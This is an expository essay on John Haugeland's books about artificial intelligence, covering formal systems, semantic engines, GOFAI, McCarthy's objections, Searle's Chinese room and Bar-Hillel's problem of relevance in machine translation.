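# John Haugeland's Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea and the Mind Design anthologies

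## What are these books, and what puzzle about the mind do they address?

John Haugeland (1945–2010) was an American philosopher who studied the nature of mind and whether a computer could have one. MIT Press published three books of his on artificial intelligence, which were *Mind Design* (1981), an anthology; *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), a monograph; and *Mind Design II* (1997), a heavily revised second edition of the anthology. All three are about the old conjecture that thinking is a kind of computation, in which symbols are handled step by step according to rules. Haugeland thought this was a very good idea but that it might be wrong.

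Haugeland came to philosophy from physics, having earned a bachelor's degree in the subject at Harvey Mudd College in 1966. According to Herder's short biography, *John Haugeland*, he spent two years with the Peace Corps in Tonga, then went to Berkeley and completed a doctoral thesis, *Truth and Understanding*, in 1976. Hans Sluga was his official supervisor, but the memorial note *In Memoriam, John Haugeland, 1945-2010* calls Hubert Dreyfus his "de facto doctoral advisor". Dreyfus had written *What Computers Can't Do*, the best-known philosophical attack on AI research. UChicago News' *John Haugeland, scholar and former philosophy department chair, 1945-2010* reports that Haugeland taught at the University of Pittsburgh from 1974 and moved in 1999 to the University of Chicago, where he chaired the philosophy department from 2004 to 2007.

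Haugeland was a pupil of AI's fiercest critic, but his book isn't hostile to the field. John Ogilvie (1986), in *Book Reviews* for *AI Magazine*, judged him neither strongly for AI nor strongly against it. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field, objected to a good deal of the book in a draft review but praised Haugeland's fair-mindedness.

### The three books

*Mind Design* opens with a long introduction by Haugeland, "Semantic Engines", followed by twelve essays by philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists, including one by Haugeland himself. In the first edition's acknowledgments, quoted in Varol Akman's (1998) review of *Mind Design II*, Haugeland presents the book as a sequel to Alan Ross Anderson's small 1964 anthology, *Minds and Machines*. Every essay Haugeland chose was newer than Anderson's book.

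*Mind Design II* came out in March 1997. It keeps four of the old essays and adds Alan Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" and eleven more recent pieces. Akman found that many chapters assume little specialized background, and he recommended the volume for courses on AI and philosophy, especially graduate courses. Carl Craver and Colin Klein produced a further revision, *Mind Design III* (2023), after Haugeland's death.

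The 1985 book is a continuous argument of 287 pages by one author. The trade record for *Artificial Intelligence* (1985) gives its readership as college students and professionals, and the publisher's blurb on Schweitzer Online promises a treatment "entirely in non-technical terms". It has six chapters:

1. "Saga of the Modern Mind" is the history. It runs from Copernicus and Galileo through Hobbes and Descartes to Hume, by which time philosophers had come to doubt any built-in tie between a thought and the thing it is a thought of.
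2. "Automatic Formal Systems" explains what a computer is by comparing it with a game that plays itself, and argues that the same game can exist in very different materials.
3. "Semantics" takes up how the pieces in such a game could mean anything.
4. "Computer Architecture" compares the machine designs of Babbage, Turing, von Neumann, McCarthy and Newell, and ends with the suggestion that the mind may have an architecture all its own.
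5. "Real Machines" looks at what AI had achieved: early machine translation, the General Problem Solver (GPS), and SHRDLU, a program that conversed about a simulated world of toy blocks.
6. "Real People" turns to differences between people and programs, among them mental images, feelings and a person's stake in how things turn out.

Ogilvie found the last chapter "full of little gems" and thought the fourth chapter's survey of machine designs "could not be better", but he wanted more about current research. The book covers several leading proposals for representing knowledge in a single footnote. McCarthy similarly complained, in *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence* (1987), that it has nothing on mathematical logic as a way for a machine to represent facts, or on expert systems, the commercial programs of the 1980s that applied specialists' rules to problems. These gaps are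 real, but some were deliberate, because Haugeland was writing about a particular enterprise and most working software fell outside it.

### Mind design

Haugeland used the term "mind design" for the attempt to understand the mind through its design, meaning how it is put together and how it works. The publisher's description of *Mind Design II* calls this "psychology by reverse engineering". Someone engaged in mind design is more likely to build something and try to make it work than to observe people and measure what they do, as a traditional psychologist would. The hope is that whatever makes it work will also explain the human mind.

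In *Semantic engines*, Haugeland (1981) argues that whether a project counts as AI depends on whether its builders specify their product by its computational structure, and that the material matters much less. He imagines IBM wiring and programming an intelligent robot while DuPont brews an android out of synthetic organic matter. The IBM project would probably count as AI and the DuPont project probably would not, but Haugeland warns against concluding that silicon makes the difference. Electronics is merely the convenient way to build something specified by its computational structure.

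The 1985 book defines AI as the effort to make "machines with minds, in the full and literal sense", so being useful does not make a program AI either. Haugeland says in the opening pages that he will ignore commercial ventures that make no psychological claims. He also says there that the only theoretical reason to take AI more seriously than clockwork fiction is the suggestion that our own minds run on computational principles.

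McCarthy thought this got "the *Very Idea*" wrong. He saw AI as a branch of computer science, concerned with how a machine should decide how to achieve its goals given limited information and computing resources. He compared it to linear programming, a mathematical technique for finding the best value of a quantity under constraints, which nobody takes to be a theory of people. According to McCarthy's review, AI needs only the claim that intelligent *behavior* can be produced computationally. Whether human intelligence works that way is for psychologists and physiologists to find out. Hormones, for instance, might influence thought through their varying quantities rather than through the manipulation of symbols.

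McCarthy's account is surely the better description of what most AI researchers do all day. But Haugeland was asking a different question, and his restriction makes sense for it. We learn nothing about how anybody thinks from a program that schedules trains superbly unless we have some reason to believe that people do it the same way. His conclusions are therefore about AI as a theory of mind, and they don't automatically apply to a machine that gets results in some inhuman way. He knew this and explicitly set alien intellects aside. His hunch was that a certain "human chauvinism" is part of our concept of intelligence, and that we have no other concept to use.

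### Reasoning as reckoning

The conjecture is more than three centuries old. Haugeland opens the 1981 introduction with a line from Thomas Hobbes, written in 1651: "Reasoning is but reckoning." Hobbes was a thoroughgoing materialist. As The Open University's *What is mind?* explains, he held that moving objects press on our sense organs and set up further motions inside us, and that the mind is nothing more than such matter in motion. He took reasoning to be adding and subtracting, performed on names instead of numbers. On this view, combining "animal" with "rational" to get "human being" is a case of addition.

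The lecture notes in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *The History of Artificial Intelligence* follow the 1985 book's account of the mathematical background. Galileo saw that the lines and planes of geometry could represent speeds and accelerations as well as distances. Descartes then joined geometry to algebra, so that the same equations, with the same permitted operations, could be about different things depending on how one read them. This separation of notation from subject matter raises two questions that, by Ogilvie's account, run through the whole book. What makes a notation suitable for representing something, and what makes it actually represent that thing?

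A *symbol* here is an item of a recognizable type that stands for something, such as a written word, a numeral, or a pattern of switches in a machine. The basic meanings of symbols are arbitrary; the word "cat" looks nothing like a cat. Symbols can also be combined into complex expressions, whose meanings depend on the meanings of their parts and how the parts are arranged. This is why a reader can understand a sentence that nobody has written before.

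Marcelo Dascal, writing on Hobbes's view of language, reports that Hobbes's contemporaries objected to the role his theory gave arbitrary words in thought, but were hardly troubled by its computational side. Descartes and Antoine Arnauld asked how a Frenchman and an Englishman could have the same thought if people think in words, and others feared that truth would become as arbitrary as vocabulary. Haugeland's version of the theory avoids the first objection. In a passage that McCarthy copied out, he says AI doesn't require that anyone think in English or in anything much like it. It requires only that thought take place in *some* system of symbols with the two features just described, and such a system could be common to speakers of every language.

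Standing for something is a case of what philosophers call *intentionality*, which has little to do with doing things on purpose. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, define it as "aboutness". They point out that a belief can be about icebergs, though an iceberg is not about anything. A book can be about something too. If thinking is handling symbols, a theory of thinking needs to explain how those symbols come to be about the world.

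Research built on Hobbes's conjecture is *symbolic* AI, which Haugeland named "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI, in 1985. Its main rival in these books is *connectionism*, which models thinking with networks of simple connected units. For example, a symbolic program for recognizing birds might contain one symbol for "bird", others for "feathers" and "wings", and a rule that links them. A connectionist network contains many units and a number for the strength of each connection between them. Training adjusts those numbers until the network gives the right answers, and afterward there may be no single part that stands for feathers. Connectionism takes up much of *Mind Design II*, but the puzzle in the 1981 introduction concerns symbols.

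### Three dilemmas and a chess machine

Hobbes's idea took three hundred years to catch on, partly because nobody had a computer. Haugeland thinks that three philosophical problems also stood in the way, and that the computer had "gut-level appeal" because it seemed to dispose of all three at once.

One is the problem of mind and matter. Descartes divided the world into minds, which have thoughts and feelings, and bodies, which have shapes and motions. The division is attractive, since a belief has no width, but minds and bodies plainly affect each other. A decision raises an arm, and light striking the eye leads to a perception. Yet physics is supposed to explain every motion of a body by its interactions with other bodies, so a decision could move an arm only by breaking the laws of physics.

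Another problem concerns meaning. Thoughts follow one another in a more or less reasonable order, but the laws of motion are a poor model for explaining that order, because people have to work at being reasonable and often fail, while a stone falls without effort or error. Worse, whether a rule of reasoning applies to a thought depends on what the thought means. It therefore seems that something in the head must understand the thoughts and apply the rules to them, "like a traffic cop". Philosophers call this inner person a *homunculus*. Positing one doesn't explain thinking, because the homunculus itself has to think.

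The last problem is about evidence. Electrons and distant galaxies are hard to observe only because they are too small or too far away, but Haugeland stresses that we don't even know what it would be to observe a thought objectively. Scientists can observe only behavior, and explaining behavior by beliefs and desires is too easy. A man might carry an umbrella because he expects rain, because he means to return it to a friend, or because he thinks it looks distinguished, and one can always invent more explanations. Behaviorists concluded that psychology should do without beliefs and desires, but most of what people do can't even be described in purely behavioral terms, let alone explained. Behaviorists and their opponents accused each other of scientific bankruptcy.

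It would be odd to ask what shape a chess-playing machine's decisions have, yet no one supposes that the machine has an immaterial soul. Its decisions produce movements on a teletypewriter or changes on a screen, and this poses no problem for physics. The machine follows the rules of chess and various rules of thumb for picking out promising moves. We cite these rules when we explain why it moved as it did, though they are not laws of nature, and it follows them without a little player inside, or "compunculus", as Haugeland puts it. An explanation of its play has to mention its internal reasoning, and such an explanation is hard to make up because it is difficult to devise any process that reliably yields good moves. There also seems to be a fact of the matter about which reasoning the machine went through on a given occasion.

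Haugeland asks why chess-playing people should raise philosophical dilemmas if chess-playing computers raise none. He immediately concedes that the argument "may have been a bit swift".

The chess example leaves a different gap in each problem. On mind and matter, it shows persuasively that one physical object can be correctly described both as circuits and as making decisions, with no conflict between the descriptions. But Descartes counted feelings as mental along with thoughts, and a chess program doesn't help explain feelings. On evidence, a theory written as a program has to run, which rules out many empty explanations. It doesn't rule out all of them, since two quite different programs may choose the same moves. An engineer can look at the machine's program to see which explanation is right, but no one has a human player's program to inspect.

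The problem of meaning is the hardest to dismiss, and Haugeland returned to it in 1985 as "the Paradox of Mechanical Reason", quoted at length in the Corpus Christi notes. If reasoning is the manipulation of meaningful symbols according to rational rules, something must do the manipulating, and it either takes account of what the symbols mean or doesn't. If it does, it can't be wholly mechanical, because meanings exert no physical force. If it doesn't, it can't be reasoning, because what is reasonable depends on what the symbols mean.

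In his notes on the passage, McCarthy replies, rather impatiently, by asking whether a pocket calculator pays attention to the meanings of numbers. If every step of reasoning had to rest on a prior grasp of what makes it legitimate, that grasp would need another behind it, without end, so at some point the logic has to be built into the machinery. That seems right, and it weakens the second half of the paradox, since even a person must take some steps without first consulting their meaning. But it doesn't yet explain how machinery that responds only to the shapes of symbols can be arranged so that what it does with them regularly makes sense.

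## How could moving symbols by rules amount to thinking?

For Haugeland, a *formal system* is like a game in which a player moves tokens according to rules. To define one, you only need to specify the tokens, the starting position and the moves that are legal from any position. His example is peg solitaire, which starts with 32 pegs filling all but the center hole of a cross-shaped, 33-hole board. The only legal move is to jump a peg over its neighbor into an empty hole and remove the neighbor. The goal is to finish with a single peg in the center.

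This game is *self-contained*, because the weather and the color or price of the pegs make no difference to it. It is *perfectly definite*, because a peg is either in a hole or not. And it is *finitely checkable*, because a player can tell whether a move is legal by checking a finite number of things. In 1981 Haugeland called a system with all three properties *digital*. He uses the word more narrowly in the 1985 book, as the passages collected in *Some quotes from John Haugeland's Artificial Intelligence* show. There a digital system is a set of reliable techniques for producing tokens and identifying them again, which "can succeed absolutely, totally and without qualification". He makes being playable by a player with finite powers a separate requirement.

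Definiteness matters because it stops small errors from spreading. Haugeland compares two ways of betting at poker, one with blue, red and white chips worth 100, 10 and 1, the other with tablespoons of blue, red and white sand. With chips, a player can bet exactly 613. With sand, a 2 percent error in measuring the six blue spoonfuls amounts to 12, more than the three white spoonfuls are worth. A long chain of reasoning would go wrong in the same way if each step blurred its symbols a little. The example doesn't settle whether anything in human thought or speech comes in such definite units. *Some quotes from John Haugeland's Artificial Intelligence* includes a complaint that linguists assume speech sounds do, with no evidence except their own intuitions.

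Two digital systems can look nothing alike and still be the same game. Haugeland describes a game with two baskets and 33 dominoes, each marked with a letter and a numeral. At first every domino is in the start basket except D4, which is in the finish basket, and the player tries to reverse this arrangement. A "triad" is three dominoes with the same letter and consecutive numerals, or the same numeral and consecutive letters. If the middle domino of a triad and one of the others are in the start basket, and the third is in the finish basket, the player may move each to the opposite basket.

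This game is peg solitaire in another form, though few people would guess it. Each domino corresponds to a hole on the board, and the hole has a peg in it when the domino is in the start basket. Switching D2, D3 and D4 at the opening corresponds to jumping the peg in D2 over the peg in D3 into the empty center. Haugeland calls such systems *formally equivalent*: their positions match one to one, their starting positions match, and whenever a player can get from one position to another in one system, a player can get between the matching positions in the other. So if thinking is a formal system, it doesn't matter what the tokens are made of, and neurons and transistors could in principle implement the same system.

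Algebra is also a formal system, but its tokens are whole formulas, and there are infinitely many of them. A finite set of rules can cover them all because each formula is itself a position in a smaller game that builds formulas out of letters and signs. A single rule, such as canceling a term that is added on both sides of an equation, then applies even to formulas that nobody has written yet.

### Machines that play by themselves

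Haugeland defines a computer as an *automatic formal system*, a physical device that moves the tokens by the rules without outside help, like a chess set that plays chess by itself. The theoretical ancestor of all such devices is the *Turing machine*, which the mathematician Alan Turing invented on paper. In Haugeland's slightly loosened version, it has an unlimited number of storage bins, a finite number of execution units, and an indicator that picks out one active unit, one bin to read from and one bin to write to. At each step, the active unit reads the token in the first bin, and the unit's own rule uses that token to determine which token goes into the second bin and where the indicator points next.

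Turing proved that some of these machines are *universal*. Given the right tokens (a program) in some of its bins, a universal machine will use its other bins to reproduce the moves of any other Turing machine. Church's thesis, named after the logician Alonzo Church, is that every automatic formal system has a Turing machine that can imitate it. Nobody can prove this in general, because the idea of an automatic formal system isn't precise enough, but it holds for every well-defined kind anyone has come up with. If the thesis is true, one universal machine with the right program can do what any automatic formal system can do. An ordinary digital computer is a universal machine with a limited memory.

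One object can therefore be several machines at once. A computer running a chess program is both a machine that handles bits and one that handles chess positions, and Haugeland denies that it is *really* one rather than the other. He thinks it is foolish to say that computers only shuffle ones and zeros, since the machine we care about may be several levels above the one that handles bits.

In a 2006 interview, published by Pagondiotis and Haugeland as *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland distinguishes the way a computer follows rules from the way the moon does. He grants that in one sense the moon follows a rule by staying in its orbit, but finds this uninteresting because every physical object does as much. With a computer, someone can write any of a great many rules in a code, and the computer will reliably behave in accordance with whichever one it receives.

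### Choosing a move

An average chess position has 30 or 35 legal moves, and a machine must choose one. Haugeland divides such a machine into a part that lists the legal moves and a part that picks one. Designing the part that picks is the *control problem*, and it is usually the hardest part of the job. Beginners can list the legal moves without much trouble, and amateurs differ from world champions only in how well they choose among them.

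The obvious method is to look ahead to every possible outcome. Chess is finite, so in principle this would work and make the machine invincible. But with an average of 31.6 options for each player, one full move (a turn for each side) allows 31.6 × 31.6, or about 1,000, combinations. Five full moves allow 1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵, and a typical game of forty moves allows 10¹²⁰, whereas fewer than 10¹⁸ seconds have passed since the universe began. If the machine could narrow its choice to three sensible options at each turn, five full moves would involve only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, which is still too many for a person to go through consciously but easy for a computer.

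There is no foolproof way to tell which options are sensible, since a move that looks terrible sometimes turns out to be brilliant. The machine needs *heuristics*, which are rules of thumb that usually work, whereas an *algorithm* is a procedure guaranteed to give the result. "Never trade your queen for a pawn" is a heuristic for winning, because a player occasionally wins by giving up the queen, but it is an algorithm for avoiding such trades. As Haugeland puts it, "The machine can infallibly follow quite fallible rules," so a program can carry out a rule of thumb exactly and still lose the game.

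This removes one common reason for thinking that machines can't reason, which is that people make mistakes while machines only do what their programs require. It also shows why chess is such a convenient example. Checkmate has an exact definition, so a programmer knows what the heuristics are for. Nobody has an exact definition of a good poem or even a normal conversation, so a large part of the work in those cases is finding out what would count as success.

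### How the tokens come to mean something

Nothing so far gives the tokens any meaning. The Open University's *Interpreted automatic formal systems* points out that a knight in chess has no significance beyond the moves a player may make with it. An *interpretation* connects tokens to the outside world by systematically assigning meanings to them. In the course text's example of a weather program, the computer treats the value at some memory location as a mere token, but to the people who built and use the program it stands for the air pressure at a particular spot.

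Haugeland says that tokens can lead two lives, one as counters in a game and one as symbols with meanings. This raises the question of why moves that follow the rules of the game should also make sense given what the symbols mean. In logic and mathematics the answer is well understood. Suppose that each token is a sentence, a position is a collection of sentences, and a move adds a sentence to the collection. The rules are *truth-preserving* if they never let a player add a false sentence to a collection of true ones. If a game with such rules starts from true axioms, every later position will also contain only true sentences. As Haugeland puts it, "If you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself."

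This is Haugeland's answer to the Paradox of Mechanical Reason, which he summed up as "if it reasons, it can't be mechanical" (quoted in the class notes *Tuesday 1/29*). A theorem-proving machine operates without using the meanings of its symbols, yet those meanings would justify each of its moves. The logicians who chose the axioms and showed that the rules preserve truth could hardly have done so without considering what the symbols mean, but they did this once, beforehand, and no one inside the machine has to repeat it at every step.

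Everything such a system proves is true, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent formalization of arithmetic can prove every arithmetical truth. Haugeland puts this in a footnote and reports that most people think it makes no difference to cognitive science.

An automatic formal system whose semantics takes care of itself in this way is a *semantic engine*, a term Haugeland borrows from Daniel Dennett. A skeptic might reply that the meanings are still whatever we choose to read into the machine. Haugeland answers with a code puzzle, in which we find a machine that prints strings of ordinary digits and arithmetical signs, such as "=5=1÷". The strings are gibberish when read in the usual way, but the marks might have other meanings. In scheme A, "=" stands for nine, "5" for "divided by", "1" for "equals" and "÷" for eight. In scheme B, "=" stands for one, "5" for "plus", "1" for "equals"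 and "÷" for two. Each scheme also assigns meanings to the other eleven marks.

| Output | Scheme A | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|
| =5=1÷ | 9 ÷ 9 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 71÷92× | 1 = 83 + 7 | 9 = 27 ÷ 3 |
| =÷3−1−8 | 98 − 6 = 62 | 12 × 4 = 48 |
| 84−1×5= | 2 × 6 = 7 ÷ 9 | 8 − 4 = 3 + 1 |

Scheme A produces what look like equations but are wildly false, while Scheme B produces truths every time. There are over a trillion ways to assign the usual meanings to the fifteen marks, and almost all of them produce nonsense.

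A single output wouldn't be enough to determine the right reading. Someone who had seen only "=5=1÷" could just as well take it to mean 2 + 2 = 4. That guess also fits the next string, which could then read 8 = 40 ÷ 5. But it fails on "=÷3−1−8", because no way of assigning the remaining digits and signs makes that string true. The more the machine prints, the fewer readings fit, which is also how people break codes. Scheme B is useful for prediction, too. If the machine has printed "7401", which reads "9 − 6 =", the next mark should be "×", the mark for three, which we couldn't have predicted from the shapes of the marks.

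Müller (2011) takes a stricter view in *Interaction and Resistance*. He holds that meaning is not part of a computing system, that people attribute it from outside, and that it is irrelevant to how the system functions. He is right that the machine in the example would print the same strings if nobody cracked the code. But it doesn't follow that every reading is equally good, and that is all Haugeland needs at this stage. Haugeland leaves for later the problem of original intentionality, which is whether the meanings belong to the machine itself.

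### Where truth is not enough

Arithmetic is an easy case because only truth matters there. Questions, commands and jokes are neither true nor false, and a person who said only true things could still make no sense. Haugeland therefore settles for a vaguer standard. Under a good interpretation, a system's outputs consistently make reasonable sense, given its inputs and its other outputs.

Haugeland takes several conditions for interpreting a system's symbols from other philosophers. The system should be rational, which means it draws obvious conclusions and tends to get rid of contradictions. It should also be reliably connected to the world. If a token regularly appears when a rabbit runs past, an interpretation on which it means "Lo, a flaming giraffe" is probably wrong. The system should be cooperative in conversation. If asked for the capital of Illinois, a system that answers "Chicago"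 is wrong but makes more sense than one that answers with a true statement about addition. It also shouldn't keep doing things like proposing marriage to its own spouse.

Haugeland calls this list "motley" and admits that he knows of no satisfactory account of what making sense is. In logic, following the rules is enough to keep the semantics right, because someone can prove that the rules preserve truth. But no one can state precisely what the rules of ordinary thought should preserve (he suggests "nonasininity"), so no one can prove that they preserve it. A programmer can only try some rules and see whether the results are sensible. The argument establishes that a mechanical process can handle symbols in ways that fit their meanings, which the paradox seemed to rule out. Haugeland describes cognitive science as a bet on the further hypothesis that all of human thought works this way.

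### What GOFAI claims

The 1985 book defines GOFAI, the research based on this hypothesis, by two claims. The first is that we deal with things intelligently because of "our capacity to think about them reasonably", which includes thinking we aren't conscious of. The second is that this capacity amounts to "a faculty for internal 'automatic' symbol manipulation". Either claim could be false while the other was true. People might deal with things mostly by skill and habit, with little reasoning, or they might reason constantly by some process that doesn't use symbols.

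In a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, Haugeland explained why the claims had seemed so promising. Computer scientists had realized in the 1950s that calculating with numbers is a special case of what computers do. Formal logic is symbol manipulation by explicit rules, and people had associated logic with thinking since Aristotle. Thinking is much more than logical inference, but it became plausible that the rest was symbol manipulation too.

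Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, had proposed a similar idea in 1976, the *physical symbol system hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that such systems have "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action", in the wording that Müller quotes. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system, and "sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organized to have general intelligence.

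Müller treats GOFAI mainly as the claim that manipulating symbols is sufficient for intelligence, but Haugeland's two claims are about people. They imply that some arrangement of symbols is sufficient, since people would be examples of it, but not that symbols are necessary, since a Martian might be intelligent without them. If a symbol-manipulating machine could be fully intelligent even though people think in some other way, Newell and Simon would be right about sufficiency and GOFAI would be wrong as a theory of people.

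Newell and Simon also have a different account of meaning from Haugeland's. According to the reading notes of bnnyng, they say that an expression *designates* an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. They use "interpretation" for what the machine does when it carries out a process that an expression designates, whereas Haugeland uses the word for what we do when we make sense of a machine's outputs. Newell and Simon's definition ties symbols to the world more directly than Haugeland's account, in which that tie is only one of several things an interpretation has to get right.

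### McCarthy's objection

Before McCarthy complained that AI is a branch of computer science and not a theory of people, he had been more favorable to Haugeland. In a February 1987 draft of his review, he wrote that Haugeland had the very idea "essentially correct". He began the March draft with "Alas" and accused Haugeland of regarding AI as "a branch of biology".

"Biology" is an odd word for it, since Haugeland thought that brain tissue mattered no more than silicon. He wrote that AI has more to do with "abstract principles of mental organization" than with computer technology, in a passage that McCarthy copied out and labeled "a muddle". If Haugeland is right, AI, psychology and the philosophy of mind all have the same subject. Elsewhere in his notes, McCarthy objects to Haugeland's statement that GOFAI's thesis is a claim about the world that could be false, and calls the thesis "more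 like an open mathematical conjecture". That description fits McCarthy's own thesis, that some program could behave intelligently, but not a thesis about what goes on in people's heads, which is false if their heads work differently.

McCarthy's example of hormones that influence thought through their quantities shows how one of the two theses could be true and the other false. The example didn't trouble McCarthy, who wrote that a programmer could add a digital simulation of the hormones to the program unless the processes were too extensive to simulate economically. Haugeland had been much less hopeful about such simulations in 1981, arguing that they work only where a few variables matter, and that the physiology of a rat full of strange drugs involves billions of possible interactions. But even a successful simulation would not vindicate GOFAI, because it would show that part of what makes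 us intelligent isn't symbol manipulation.

In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) places AI within computer science but gives it the job of finding out how much of cognition, if any, is computable. This seems a fair compromise between McCarthy, who treats AI as part of computer science, and Haugeland, who asks whether thinking is computation. Haugeland says he keeps his scope narrow because AI matters for its bearing on how people think, which is a good enough reason to leave out expert systems.

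Leaving out mathematical logic is still unjustified. McCarthy valued logic because it lets a machine take in a fact without anyone knowing in advance how the fact will be used, much as people can learn from an author who died long ago. His example of a program without this ability was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned how much weight to give to features such as the number of kings on each side. Checkers books explain that one king can pin two opposing pieces against the edge of the board, and that this can decide the game some thirty moves later. Samuel's program had no way to store such advice. A programmer could have rewritten it to include that one trick, but McCarthy called this "education by brain surgery". He wanted a program that anyone could tell things to without knowing how it worked inside. A theory of how people think also has to explain how they can learn by being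 told, and logic was the leading proposal for how a system of symbols might do this.

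## Why did Haugeland doubt that such machines would be intelligent, and how do his doubts stand now?

Haugeland closed his 1981 introduction with two ways the bet on semantic engines might go wrong. According to the *hollow shell* argument, a semantic engine could behave just like someone who understands and still understand nothing, because it lacks some essential ingredient. According to the *poor substitute* argument, no semantic engine will ever behave that well. Haugeland compares them to two opinions about making wine from coal tar: that nothing made from coal tar can be wine, whatever it tastes like, and that nobody will ever get it to taste like wine. A blind tasting could settle the question of taste, but it would not persuade someone who thinks wine has to come from grapes.

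Haugeland thought the poor substitute argument "much more likely to succeed". His main doubt was therefore a prediction, which we can now check against forty-five years of results.

### What could a perfect imitation lack?

The obvious candidate for what the machines might be missing is consciousness. Haugeland concedes that cognitive science explains almost nothing about what consciousness is. But he replies that nobody else has explained it either, so nobody can be sure that understanding requires it, or that a large and sophisticated semantic engine wouldn't have it. At best, this reply leaves the question open, because the same ignorance prevents cognitive scientists from claiming that the machine is conscious.

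Another candidate is *original intentionality*. A smoke signal is about something only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is borrowed, or *derivative*. Original intentionality is the kind a thing has in its own right, and many people would say that thoughts have it and a computer's tokens don't. Haugeland replies that, unless we appeal to magic, original intentionality must depend on how a thing is built and how it is disposed to act in its surroundings. A book does nothing with the opinions in it, which is one reason we attribute them to its author. A perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them, and change them when it met contrary evidence, so they would seem to be its own.

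Haugeland also considers the objection that a thing may have to care about what it says to really mean it. He answers that the popular picture of computers as cold calculators is what is in dispute. If people are semantic engines, some semantic engines care about things. If a robot seemed sympathetic or embarrassed at the right moments, it would be very difficult to insist that it was an unfeeling hunk of metal, "especially if this very remark 'hurt its feelings'".

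The philosopher John Searle had published the most famous hollow shell argument, the *Chinese room*, in 1980. Suppose a program for conversing in Chinese consists of a way to receive and send sentences, a store of common-sense knowledge, rules for choosing replies, and a processor that follows the rules. Searle points out that he could do the processor's job himself if someone wrote the rules in English. He would produce fluent Chinese without understanding a word of it, so he concludes that a computer running the program wouldn't understand Chinese either.

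In his 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, Haugeland agrees that Searle, as the processor, would understand no Chinese, but calls this "quite beside the point". Nobody had suggested that the processor would understand Chinese; the hope was that the whole system would. Searle had replied that he could memorize the rules and the store of knowledge, so that nothing in the system lay outside him, and still not understand. But Haugeland had argued in 1981 that one physical object can be several machines at once. By the same reasoning, a man who had memorized the rules might house a second system with abilities he doesn't share. This doesn't prove that the second system understands anything, but it makes asking the man a bad way to find out.

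### The box in the pen

Haugeland's poor substitute argument starts by suggesting that computers excel at tasks where few considerations matter and all of them are well defined, such as formal games. He thought it was an open question whether everyday intelligence is a more complicated version of the same thing.

His favorite illustration comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation. In 1960 Bar-Hillel told his colleagues that fully automatic, high-quality translation was "just a dream which will not come true in the foreseeable future" (quoted in Asia Times, 2020). He thought they should settle for partly automated systems. According to Nirenburg (1995), Bar-Hillel's central argument was that a machine must be able to process meaning to translate really well without help.

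Bar-Hillel's example was "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or a playpen. Most other languages don't have this ambiguity, so a translator has to choose. People choose the playpen at once, because a typical box won't fit inside a fountain pen. A program could easily store the sizes of boxes and pens along with everything else about them. The difficulty is determining that size is what matters here, which Haugeland calls the *problem of relevance*.

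A program could try working through its facts until some combination settled the question. But with 1,000 facts about boxes and pens, it would have 499,500 pairs of facts to consider and more than 166 million triples. Context makes things worse. If the preceding sentence is "They never found the microfilm," the box may be tiny and the pen may be a fountain pen after all. A chess program faces a similar explosion of possibilities, but the rules of chess fix what could matter, and a conversation has no such rules.

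Haugeland had already collected harder cases in a 1979 essay, "Understanding Natural Language", which Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* summarizes. In "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet," readers know by common sense that the raincoat was wet, though grammatically "it" could be the bathtub. In another example, a man called Khoja sees the moon in a well and tries to fish it out with a hook. The hook snags on a rock, then breaks loose, and Khoja lands on his back and is proud to see the moon back in the sky. To follow the story, a reader has to keep track of both what happened and what Khoja thinks happened.

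The essay's most ambitious claim rests on a story about a friend of Haugeland's who kept a white rat. A dog frightened the rat, which ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it, and she "very sheepishly" let down her jeans in public to get it out. German has several equivalents of "sheepish", some closer to "simple" or "stupid" and others to "bashful". Haugeland argues that a translator must appreciate her embarrassment to pick the right one, and that appreciating embarrassment requires a sense of oneself that events can compromise. Computers have no such sense, he says, and "don't give a damn". Here he treats caring as something a machine needs in order to perform well, so the claim belongs to the poor substitute argument and evidence can count against it.

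In 2006 Haugeland reported that GOFAI had struggled with the problem of relevance for at least a generation and that the results were "never better than dismal". He didn't claim that the problem was unsolvable in principle. This put him close to Rapaport, an optimist about AI, who holds that no proof of AI's impossibility is generally accepted and that there is thus no logical reason to expect AI to fall short of human intelligence.

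Haugeland thought GOFAI's neglect of perception and skill was more telling than its trouble with relevance. People read maps, build machines and keep up intricate social practices, and he held that language and these abilities depend on each other. GOFAI treated seeing and moving as mere input and output for the symbol system. According to Haugeland, the real reason for this neglect was that nobody had any serious idea how to build perception and skill.

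Haugeland had reason to give this more weight than the trouble with relevance, which better heuristics could conceivably have fixed while leaving GOFAI's picture of the mind intact. He denied that knowing how to knit or ride a bicycle consists of beliefs at all. If he was right, even a perfect store of facts with perfect access to it would leave out much of our grasp of the world. He thought language also depends on such skilled know-how, because people master a vocabulary only through it.

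### Whose meanings are they?

Dennett and Haugeland illustrate derivative intentionality with a soft-drink machine that accepts American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a state we can read as "quarter here". A worthless slug of the right kind puts it into the same state, and then we say the machine has made a mistake. Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama, where for some years the quarter-balboa worked in vending machines just as a quarter did. If a Panamanian bottler picks the machine to collect quarter-balboas, the same state now means "quarter-balboa here", and an American quarter counts as a slug. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so what it detects and what counts as an error depend on what people want it for.

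Few philosophers would object to this account of a vending machine, but they disagree over whether people are any different. Dennett, who writes much of the article in his own voice, thinks they aren't. A shopping list on paper has only borrowed intentionality, and he holds that the same is true of a list you keep in your head. He names Haugeland among those who share his doubts about original intentionality.

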